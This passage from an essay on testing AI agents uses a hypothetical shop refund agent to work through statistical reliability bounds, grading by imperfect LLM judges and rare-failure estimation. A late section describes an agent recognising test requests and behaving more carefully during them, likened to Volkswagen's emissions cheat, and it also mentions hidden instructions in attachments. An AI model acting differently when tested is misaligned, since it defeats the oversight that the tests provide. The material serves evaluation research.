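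Driverless cars are an intermediate case. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, start from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. (Waymo's driverless cars had covered roughly 275 million miles by mid-2026, but in public service rather than in a test beforehand.) Any death would increase the distance required. If the cars kill people at about the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would require the fleet to drive until 96 people had died, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

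Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, at 77 and 190 reported cases per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough to test either rate. Inferring the death rate from these results only works if the ratio of crashes to deaths is the same for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the test gives no information about that.

The refund agent is much easier to test than an aircraft because its reliability target is modest and the shop can run many copies at once, without waiting for real customers. Butler and Finelli allow that a slow system is testable if engineers can run its inputs much faster than they arrive in service. If each simulated request cost 10 cents, 300,000 requests would cost $30,000. Grading would cost more, since a person who spent two minutes checking each request would need 10,000 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

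### What a clean record predicts

The upper confidence bound concerns the failure rate, but a manager may want to know how long the agent will keep working without causing harm. Littlewood and Strigini answer this with Bayesian statistics. An assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and revises it as results come in.

Let the unknown failure rate be *λ*, so that the system survives a further time *t* with probability e^(−*λt*). Someone who knows nothing about the system might treat all values of *λ* as equally plausible. Once the system has run for a time *t*₀ without failure, the high values have become less plausible. Each value now gets a weight of e^(−*λt*₀), which is the chance that a system with that rate would have lasted so long. To get the overall chance of surviving another *t*, average e^(−*λt*) with these weights:

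P(no failure for a further *t*) = ∫ e^(−*λt*) e^(−*λt*₀) d*λ* / ∫ e^(−*λt*₀) d*λ* = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the answer is one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for another thousand. After 30 clean days, the refund agent has an even chance of 30 more, and a 1 in 31 chance of a harmful action the next day. If the shop wants to be 95% sure of a clean month, it needs 19 clean months first. Anyone who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first watch the system run for a billion hours without failure.

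Littlewood and Strigini expect objections to this way of representing ignorance, and reply that a different vague prior would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude. The result depends on how little evidence the test provides, and only a strong prior can change it much. In one of their examples, engineers want a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand, so they essentially have to believe the system meets that target before they begin testing.

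### What evidence from before the test can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have verified a safety mechanism or have records of similar products. But this knowledge is hard to turn into a full prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. That requires far more detail than most experts can justify, and when a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on that detail.

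Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by asking for less. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states only a probability *θ* that the system meets some strict engineering goal *ε*, along with a floor below which no failure rate is credible. Infinitely many priors fit such a statement. The method finds the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion and uses that. For a clean test, this worst prior places all the favourable belief exactly at the goal, and all the doubt just above the bound *p* that the assessor wants to claim, where a bad system is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. After *n* clean tests, the confidence that the failure rate is below *p* is at least

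*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the 275 million miles. Suppose the engineering goal is a car a hundred times safer than a human driver, and the claim is only that it is as safe as one. With 90% prior confidence in the goal, 69 million clean miles are enough for 95% confidence in the claim. With 10% prior confidence, the car needs 476 million. The other figures in this table come from putting different values into the same formula, with a goal of 1 in 10 million for the refund agent:

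| Prior confidence in the goal | Driverless car: miles without a death | Refund agent: requests without harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 519,000 |
| 50% | 273 million | 297,000 |
| 90% | 69 million | 75,500 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

As the last row shows, an assessor who is already 95% sure that the system meets the goal needs no test at all, so the source of that confidence matters. Zhao and colleagues would base it on the fraction of similarly built and verified systems that turned out to be as good as hoped. They expect such evidence for the simpler safety mechanisms around a car's learned core, such as one that stops the car, but not for the core itself. Engineers can verify these mechanisms by conventional methods. The shop's equivalent is the payment cap in ordinary software. Verifying the cap would justify strong confidence that the agent never pays out 5,000 dollars without approval,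 but hardly any confidence that it never pays 50 dollars to a thief.

By design, the method cannot support a failure rate below the engineering goal, however far the car drives without a failure, because the assessor gave no reason to believe in one. It can also require much more driving after a death than an ordinary uniform prior would. With 90% prior confidence, a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles needs 3.9 billion miles if there has been one death, compared with 1.15 billion under the uniform prior. This is because, in the worst case compatible with the assessor's beliefs, a good car is nearly perfect and would almost certainly not have killed anyone, so a single death is strong evidence that the car is bad.

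Later work, such as *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), extends the method to evidence from a different setting. But in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, one of the method's developers conceded that strong claims are still hard to prove and depend heavily on prior confidence. The table seems to me to support this, since the method shows how much difference a prior makes but cannot supply one.

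Expert judgement without any test is weaker than it sounds. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, shows that if *x* is the expert's doubt and *y* the claimed failure rate, the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as *x* + *y* − *xy*. If an expert is 99% sure that the agent's rate of harm is below 1 in 100,000, that chance could be about 1%, so the shop would not be cautious in assuming 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of the 1% comes from the expert's doubt, because the expert has not ruled out that the system always fails if the claim is wrong.

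The British nuclear industry faced this problem in the early 1990s. The software meant to shut down the Sizewell B reactor in an emergency had a target of no more than 1 failure in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure. Bishop and colleagues recount that regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 instead, after a review found that a simpler hardware system could provide more of the protection. Extensive statistical tests supported the 1 in 1,000 figure only after the reactor was licensed.

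A simple backup can also help justify a low claimed failure rate. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a system with two channels, one that does the complicated work and one so simple that it may contain no faults. The chance that both fail is at most the probability that the first fails multiplied by the probability that the second contains a fault. Failures of two programs are rarely independent, but these probabilities can be multiplied because the second measures whether the simple channel has any fault, not how often it fails. In the worked example, both probabilities are 1 in 1,000, so their product is 1 in 1,000,000. The assessor then adds 1 in 100,000 for common-cause failures, such as those from a misunderstood requirement, which raises the total to about 1.1 in 100,000.

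That would nearly meet the shop's target, and ordinary testing and verification could support each of the two claims it relies on. But it only works for harms that a very simple program can recognise. Such a program can tell whether an order already has a refund, but not whether a letter is forged.

### When the tests resemble each other

So far every calculation has treated the tests as independent, like throws of the same die. Some engineers think this is wrong for software in general. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program that works correctly 65,535 times and is then certain to fail because a counter overflows. Another program mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure and then failed on 29 February 2020. Running a million copies for an hour each would not have revealed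 either fault. DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, accordingly does not accept failure rates for software, although IEC 61508 allows statistical testing.

Defenders answer that the randomness is in the inputs. A program may always fail on a certain input, but nobody knows when that input will arrive. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, add that even the critics have to argue that their preferred practices make accidents less frequent, which is itself a claim about probability. I find this convincing, and the case is stronger for a language model, since the same request can end differently on two runs. But the leap-year example is a fair objection to how the shop would probably test. If it ran all 300,000 requests in one afternoon, it would learn nothing about failures that depend on the date or on what the agent has stored over several weeks.

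A more ordinary problem is that test requests are often variations of each other. Suppose the shop's staff write 3,000 scenarios, and a language model turns each into 100 requests by changing the names, the goods and the wording. If the agent mishandles one version, it is more likely to mishandle the others. The formula for the effective number of votes in a panel also applies here. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the number of independent tests is

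300,000 / (1 + (100 − 1) × 0.1) ≈ 27,500

A run with no failures then gives a bound of about 1 in 9,200, roughly eleven times the shop's limit. To meet the limit just by running more requests, the shop would need almost 3.3 million. It would do better to write more scenarios. With 30,000 scenarios and 10 versions of each, the same 300,000 requests are equivalent to about 158,000 independent ones.

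This is only an approximation when failures are so rare, and the correlation is hard to estimate. If the test produced no harmful actions, the results can't show whether harmful actions cluster. The shop could measure how milder failures cluster, such as unnecessary requests for receipts, and hope that the serious ones behave similarly. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, more cautiously include correlation in conservative Bayesian inference, with a separate unknown for the chance that one failure follows another. The assessor then has to state how confident they are that the runs are dependent.

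The same issue arises with agents that get several attempts at a long task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives bounds on the probability that such an agent succeeds at something dangerous, but warns against treating them as unconditional because they rest on assumptions that audits do not test. The certified bound can change a lot when those assumptions change.

### When the grader makes mistakes

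Computing is now cheap enough that the number of tests is less of an obstacle than it was in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that this makes doubts about the test oracle, the person or program that judges whether an output is right, matter more. For the refund agent, the oracle would probably be another language model, because human review would mean paying for 10,000 hours of reading.

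Suppose this judge misses half of the harmful actions. A clean result then shows only that *detected* harmful actions are rarer than 3/*n*, and the true rate could be twice as high. After 300,000 requests the bound is 1 in 50,000, and the shop needs 600,000 requests to lower it back to 1 in 100,000. In general the bound is 3/(*sn*), where *s* is the share of failures that the judge catches. If *s* is zero, there is no bound, however many tests the shop runs.

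*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. In another batch, the gate caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people found. Typical defects were items that appeared in the cart without being ordered and confirmations that referred to an earlier offer.

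The language model behind the gate did flag these kinds of problems. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned the cart or the confirmation step. But its scoring scheme had no category for such problems, so it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The scores didn't affect the gate anyway, because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. The test conversations deliberately included many difficult cases, so the gate might perform better with ordinary customers. Human reviewers are imperfect too. When two of them independently read 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common.

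A judge can also raise false alarms, and when failures are rare, these can far outnumber the real ones. Suppose the judge catches every harmful action but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. In 300,000 requests, an agent exactly at the shop's limit would produce about 3 real alarms and 300 false ones. The number of false alarms will commonly vary by 17 in either direction by chance, so the 3 real ones would not noticeably change the total.

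If the judge's error rates are known, there is a standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the fact that flagged cases are a mixture of real failures and false alarms. With *f* for the false-alarm rate, solving for the true rate gives the version in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026):

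true rate = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in *s* and *f*, which must be estimated from cases with known answers. The correction works tolerably when failures are common. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a language model that had to recognise similar pairs of review comments found 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of the 94 others, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. Whenever it flagged less than 3.2% of a collection, the formula gave a negative number, which the researchers replaced with zero.

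For a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the correction is useless. The shop would have to know the false-alarm rate to within about 1 in 100,000, and measuring a rate of 0.1% that precisely would take about 38 million harmless requests with known answers. The corrected estimate is also less precise when the judge is weak. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), its variance grows with 1/(*s* − *f*)², so halving *s* − *f* quadruples the variance. The same study finds that comparisons between two models can be biased if the judge's error rates differ between them but the researchers correct both with the same *s* and *f*.

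An easier way to handle false alarms is to have people read everything the judge flags, which takes about ten hours for 303 requests. Missed failures are harder to find because they are somewhere among the other 299,697 requests. If the staff read 3,000 of those at random and find no harm, they can conclude only that the judge misses harm in fewer than 1 request in 1,000, and that bound is a hundred times the limit.

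The shop can estimate how often the judge catches failures by planting some. If it adds 200 staged wrongful payments to the test and the judge catches 190, the catch rate is about 95%, and the bound rises by only about 5%. This assumes that real failures are as easy to spot as staged ones, which is doubtful for the kinds that nobody thought to stage.

The records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can stop a driverless car, and a log that counts the monitor's failures without distinguishing needless stops from missed dangers. They prove that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can be dangerously optimistic. Some failures are hard to classify afterwards. If the monitor stops the car and nothing happens, someone has to work out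 what the car would have done otherwise. The shop has the same problem whenever a checker blocks a payment, since the customer may have been honest.

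## Can test results be carried over to real use and to rare failures?

Even with perfect grading, a test measures the agent's failure rate only on the requests in the test. Customers will send a different mix of requests, and some failures are too rare to appear in any practical number of tests. Engineers have methods for both problems, but these rely on assumptions that the test results can't confirm.

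### Weighting the results by use

An agent's failure rate depends on its operational profile, the mix of inputs it receives in real use. Suppose the shop divides its requests into simple and disputed ones, and the agent decides 0.1% of the simple ones and 4% of the disputed ones wrongly. (These are wrong decisions of every kind, which are far more common than harmful actions.) The overall rate is a weighted average:

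failure rate = share of simple requests × 0.1% + share of disputed requests × 4%

| Mix | Simple | Disputed | Failure rate | Wrong decisions per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 50% | 50% | 2.05% | 205 |
| Normal use | 95% | 5% | 0.295% | 29.5 |
| After a rise in disputes | 80% | 20% | 0.88% | 88 |

The agent is the same in all three rows. If wrong decisions tripled from 29.5 to 88 a day, a manager might blame the latest model version when the cause was a batch of faulty kettles. The half-and-half test set is still reasonable. Disputed requests are only 5% of normal use but cause about two thirds of the wrong decisions, so the shop should test them heavily, as long as it applies the right weights afterwards.

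A change in the mix of requests also weakens the 3/*n* bound from a clean test. Suppose the shop tests 300,000 requests in the normal mix and sees no harmful action. The bound is then 1 in 100,000. This result is compatible with an agent that causes harm on 1 in 5,000 disputed requests and never on simple ones. If disputes then rise to 20% of requests, that agent's overall rate is 1 in 25,000, four times the limit. In general, the shop must multiply the bound by the largest factor by which any request type's share has grown. If the test left out a request type altogether, it gives no bound.

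The agent may also never have been trained on the missing type. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) counts the training data as part of a system's operating environment, so no one can claim that a system is reliable for an object that never appears in that data.

The shop can estimate its profile from past requests without grading them. But those requests went to human staff. If customers discover that the agent accepts a certain story about a lost parcel, more of them will tell it, so the agent's weaknesses can change the profile. An assessor can allow for this by treating the weights as uncertain. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues do so in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). They arrange a language model's tasks in a hierarchy, such as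 Python and C++ within coding, and weight the results at each level. Results on one programming language also inform the estimate for the other, which helps when one has few tests. Their method assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, and they exclude agents whose tasks depend on each other through memory or tools. If the refund agent keeps notes on its customers, the method does not cover it.

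### Dividing the inputs into small cells

Two types of request are a crude division, since some disputes are much harder than others. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the inputs of a classifier into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. They want the probability that the classifier mislabels the next random input:

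misclassification probability = sum over all cells of (share of use × misclassification probability in the cell)

Their main example comes from a challenge set by the train maker Siemens Mobility. The inputs are points in a square with sides of length 1, and the classifier has to assign each point to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The assessment has four steps:

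1. Divide the inputs into cells. From the closest points with different labels, Dong and colleagues estimated a separation distance of 0.004013. They made the cells slightly smaller, 0.004 wide, which gave 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate each cell's share of use. They replaced each data point with a smooth hill and added up the hills, a technique called kernel density estimation. The height at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, gives its share.
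3. Estimate the misclassification probability in each cell. They took random points from the cell and counted how often the classifier's answer differed from the cell's correct label, which they took from the data points inside it. If a cell contained points with different labels, they cautiously assumed that the classifier was always wrong there.
4. Combine the estimates. They multiplied the two numbers for each cell, added up the products and carried the statistical uncertainty through to an upper bound.

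They repeated this for two other sets of points, one sparse and one dense:

| Data | Cells | Error on the test set | Average over cells, equally weighted | Estimate weighted by use | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

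In the main example, weighting by use raises the estimate by nearly two thirds, because the points are most common near the middle of the square, where the two classes meet and the classifier makes most of its mistakes.

The upper bounds are suspiciously close to the estimates. They match the published formula only if the column the paper labels "variance" contains standard deviations. If the numbers were variances, the bound in the main example would be 0.88%. The calculation also assumes that errors in different cells are independent and so largely cancel out. But the smoothing width was 0.2, or 50 cells, so neighbouring cells get their shares from almost the same data, and their errors will tend to go in the same direction.

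The gap between the estimates and the test errors is more worrying. The test error is nearly four times the estimate in the main example, and almost ten times with sparse data. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers being very robust to small input changes. However, their method assumes that the data represent real use. If the test points also represent real use, the test error directly estimates the same probability, and the two numbers should roughly agree.

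Cells without any data may explain part of the gap. Nobody knows the correct label for such a cell, so Dong and colleagues use the label that the classifier gives most often to random points in it. If the classifier is wrong everywhere in the cell, its wrong answer becomes the label, and the cell's estimated misclassification probability is zero. An assessor most needs to find the regions where the classifier does very badly, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is a strong one if such regions exist.

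All of this is harder for images. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and merely splitting the range of each number in half would produce a number of cells more than 59,000 digits long. Dong and colleagues therefore use a neural network to compress each picture to 8 or 16 numbers and estimate the shares of use from those. They then test small neighbourhoods around a random sample of the pictures they have. This avoids the vote on empty cells, but the result covers only the surroundings of pictures already collected. The method also treats the errors in the estimated shares as negligible.

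The method can still be useful for comparing classifiers. Dong and colleagues tried it on a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. They trained one version on deliberately disturbed pictures, which usually makes a classifier steadier, but that version's average precision on signs fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. They concluded that such training can reduce reliability if it lowers accuracy too much, which an engineer who tested only for steadiness could have missed.

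The refund agent's inputs probably could not be divided like this. The method works only if similar inputs have the same correct answer, but "I have returned the kettle" and "I have not returned the kettle" differ by one word and should get different answers.

### Situations that engineers can name

A coarser division avoids some of these problems. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide a vehicle's operational envelope into situations such as "rain at night". They keep a separate count of successes and failures for each situation and weight the results by how often it occurs. They tested the method on a detector that looks for people in photographs taken from cars:

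| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The detector found 5 of the 22 people in fog, or 23%. The estimate is 25% because the method starts each situation with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which matters only when there are few real observations. Fog already looks like a real weakness, since a standard 95% interval runs from about 8% to 45%, well below the overall figure. The interval would be wider if many of the 22 people were in the same few photographs. Herd and colleagues see the fog result mainly as a reason to collect more data.

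When Herd and colleagues recombined the situations, they got the same 65.3%, because the weights came from the same photographs. Weighting is useful when the mix of situations changes. For example, if a fifth of the people a car encountered were in fog at dawn or dusk and the rest in clear daylight, the detector would find about 57% of them.

When it is unclear which situation the car is in, the method divides each failure between the possible situations. If the estimated chance of rain is 80%, it counts 0.8 of a failure for rain and 0.2 for dry weather. Systematic mistakes in identifying the situation are more harmful. When Herd and colleagues deliberately filed some of the clear-weather results under fog, the detector's record in fog improved.

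The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with three possible values each make 59,049 situations, more than twice the number of people in the test. The method assumes that the failure rate within a situation stays constant, and it cannot account for situations that nobody has defined.

### Making rare failures more common

Even a correctly weighted test may contain no examples of very rare failures. Hardware engineers often respond with accelerated testing. They run a part at a higher temperature or voltage than normal so that it fails sooner, then use a model of the wear to convert the result to normal conditions. If heat makes a part age 50 times as fast, 1,000 hours in an oven count as 50,000 hours of use. This works only if the heat speeds up the same kind of failure that happens in normal use. If the oven melts the part's glue instead,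 engineers learn little about how the part wears out at room temperature.

Software does not wear out, but testers can speed up a test by filling it with difficult inputs. Herd and colleagues mention that automated-driving researchers already look for conditions that trigger failures and build accelerated tests from them. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the shop's requests includes a forged letter. If the agent handles 3,000 forged letters without a wrongful payment, the upper bound on the rate of such payments is 1 in 1,000 forged letters, or 1 in a million requests. The shop would need 3 million ordinary requests to see that many forged letters. The result covers only harm from forged letters. The shop also has to know how common they are, and the staged forgeries have to be as convincing as the real ones.

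Importance sampling does something similar with a model's answers. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a harmless answer 9,999 times and a harmful one once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the alteration. Harmless answers count as zero, and each harmful answer counts as

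weight = probability of this answer from the original model / probability of this answer from the altered model

The average over all the samples estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers 1 time in 10,000 and the altered model 1 time in 10, with every harmful answer becoming 1,000 times as likely. In 500 samples, the altered model will give about 50 harmful answers, each with a weight of 0.001. The average is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 samples, the original model would most likely give no harmful answers.

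Angell and colleagues alter the model by adding the average difference between its internal activity on safe and unsafe examples while it is answering. They tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the comparison left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, which are the ones where harm is rarest. It therefore does not show whether the method is accurate much below 1 in 10,000, although some of the published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion.

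The method can fail badly if the altered model rarely produces some kinds of harm. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the refund agent's answers is harmful, and of those harmful answers, 90% disclose an address and 10% promise money that the customer isn't owed. The altered model makes false promises often but discloses an address only once in a million answers. A run of 500 samples will almost certainly contain no disclosures, and the estimate will be about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate. If one disclosure does turn up, its weight of about 90 will push the estimate to about 18%. The method is right on average over a huge number of runs, but almost every individual run is wrong. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. It changes the model's internal values to look for an altered model that makes every kind of harmful answer more likely by a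 similar factor.

Angell and colleagues also found that the risk depends heavily on wording. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer to a request about spreading xenophobia roughly once in 8 million tries. For the worst of 25 rewordings with essentially the same meaning, the estimate was 28%. A typical rewording has a smaller effect, but an estimate for one wording is still a poor guide to how the model will respond when customers ask for the same thing in their own words.

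The shop would find this method hard to use. The method requires access to the model's internal values, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't share. Angell and colleagues also tested only single answers, while a refund takes several steps. To test a conversation, the tester needs a simulated customer and has to multiply together the weights from every turn. If the weight typically varies by a factor of 3 at each turn, it could vary by a factor of 243 after five turns, and a few samples would then dominate the average.

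Mistakes by the judge that labels answers as harmful can also inflate estimates of rare failures. When Angell and colleagues took only Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer to each request, the judge flagged 1.6% of the answers. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it flagged at least one answer for 74% of requests. A judge that wrongly flags just 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would raise at least one false alarm on 63% of requests. But the study's judge flagged answers to only 18% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, which suggests that it wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless answers.

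### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Multilevel splitting breaks one very unlikely event into a series of fairly likely ones. The tester needs a score for how close each case came to failure. From 1,000 random cases, the tester keeps the 100 with the highest scores, copies them until there are 1,000 again and changes each copy slightly at random, rejecting any change that takes the score back below the cut-off. The tester then repeats the process with a higher cut-off. If it takes nine such rounds to reach actual failures, the estimated probability is

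(1/10)⁹ = 1 in a billion

The technique takes thousands of cases per round instead of billions in total. Dong and colleagues used it to find rare misclassifications in their image experiments.

Text is harder, because changing a word at random often produces nonsense. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) therefore changes the numbers inside the model instead of the words. The paper estimates how often each of three very small language models would predict a particular unlikely word or word fragment next. The score was the model's preference for that word or fragment minus its preference for the best alternative. Earlier researchers had run more than 4 billion random inputs to estimate the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. That many inputs would produce only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion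 event, so the estimates for the rarest events are uncertain.

Parulekar and Liu compared their method, splitting, with two others. Importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs that trigger the rare word, often found none and so estimated the word's probability as zero. The second method breaks the model's internal activity into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. It avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest words. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from word to word, and some estimates were far too low. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting scored best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the other. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the second method could score better than splitting.

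Wu and Hilton (2024) had ranked the methods differently in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, placing importance sampling ahead of extrapolation from internal activity. The disagreement comes partly from the scoring. Wu and Hilton's measure is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu point out that nobody would have those probabilities in practice.

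The shop's main difficulty is choosing a score. The shop might use the probability that the agent assigns to making a payment just before it decides. This would help with a gradual failure, in which the agent becomes steadily more likely to pay a thief. But a hidden instruction in an attachment might switch the agent from certain refusal to certain payment, leaving the tester no intermediate cases to select.

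### Extrapolating from the worst requests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that do not appear in the test. For each test request, they estimate the probability that the model will respond harmfully, even if it usually doesn't. They then extrapolate from how this probability rises among the riskiest requests.

Extreme value theory predicts a simple pattern in the tail of many kinds of distribution. Let *p* be the probability of harm for the riskiest request in *n*. Jones and colleagues assume that −log₁₀ *p* is multiplied by the same factor whenever *n* grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 leads to harm with a probability of 10⁻⁵, and the riskiest in 1,000 with a probability of 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ *p* has fallen from 5 to 4, a factor of 0.8. The forecast is therefore 10⁻³·², or about 1 in 1,600, for the riskiest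 request in 10,000, and 10⁻²·⁵⁶, or about 1 in 360, for the riskiest in 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests per substance and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to predict how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the test requests. The average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more.

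Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. "Mix bleach and vinegar" and "mix vinegar and bleach" are equally dangerous, but this method would count only one of them. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. The average logarithmic error was only 0.17, a factor of about 1.5.

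The shop could use a forecast that is accurate to within a factor of 10 as a warning of trouble, but not to show that the agent meets its limit. If the forecast were 1 in 200,000, the true rate could easily be 1 in 20,000. Jones and colleagues also assume that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when the distributions differ. Thieves who adapt to the agent would violate this assumption, and the forecast could then be badly wrong even if the trend fitted the test data perfectly.

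Angell and colleagues reported accurate forecasts with a related approach, using 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the rest. But a random split will usually put rewordings of the same request in both groups, which makes the task easier than predicting the response to a completely new request.

### When a test changes the behaviour

All these methods assume that the agent treats a test request the same way as an identical real request. This can be false even for simple software. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have revealed these higher emissions.

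A language model could do something similar without anyone intending it, because anything in its input can affect its output. Simulated requests often contain clues, such as customers who all write in the same style or order numbers that don't exist. Suppose the refund agent recognises 90% of the simulated requests and is more careful with them. Then only the other 30,000 of the 300,000 requests are evidence about real use, and the bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. If the agent recognises all of them, the test gives no bound. The shop can't tell from the agent's clean record which of these cases it is in.

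The stated purpose of the work could also affect an agent's behaviour. Suppose the refund agent leaves 10% of requests unresolved when its instructions describe the work as customer service, but 16% of the same requests when the instructions describe it as fraud prevention. If the shop tests the agent under the first description and uses it under the second, the test will understate the share of unresolved requests by more than a third.

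This can happen even if the agent doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Once testers know about such a difference, they can treat the description as part of the operational profile and weight the results by how often each description occurs in real use. If half the work came under each description, the agent would leave about 13% of requests unresolved. But testers can only do this for descriptions they have thought to compare, and a new model may respond differently to the same descriptions.

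The shop could look for such effects by sending the same requests in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one that looks as real as possible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between mistake rates of 10% and 16%, it would need roughly 490 independent requests in each version. For harmful actions, detecting a difference between 1 and 2 in 100,000 would take more than 2 million requests in each version. The shop could therefore find out whether the agent makes more ordinary mistakes when requests look real, but it would have to assume that harmful actions follow the same pattern.

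A test could also use real requests. Herd and colleagues propose running a component in shadow mode, where it receives live inputs but its outputs have no effect. In the shop, the agent would propose a decision on each real request while the staff made the actual one. This provides the real operational profile and removes the clues that come from invented customers. However, the customers would be replying to the staff, not the agent. If the agent would have asked a different question, nobody knows how the customer would have answered, so shadow mode gives much better evidence about the agent's first step than about the rest of the conversation.

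## What can systematic testing and formal verification show?

The tests described so far estimate how often a system fails. Most software testers instead look for faults so that someone can repair them. Dong and colleagues distinguish this "debug testing" from "assessment testing". An assessor samples requests in the proportions in which customers send them, while a debug tester chooses requests that seem likely to cause failures.

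Debug testing can find faults without showing how often the agent fails. If the shop's staff attack the refund agent with 500 tricky requests and 30 end in harm, the 6% mostly reflects which requests they chose. Repairing the faults they find doesn't tell them the failure rate either. Suppose the agent has five faults, four that each affect 1 request in 10 million and one that affects 1 in 50,000. Repairing the first four removes 80% of the faults but only lowers the failure rate from 2.04 to 2.00 in 100,000, still twice the shop's limit. Repairing only the fifth would cut it to 0.04. The staff can't tell these cases apart without knowing how often each fault causes failures in real use. They may also stop finding new failures because they have run out of ideas for tests, even though faults remain.

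### Coverage

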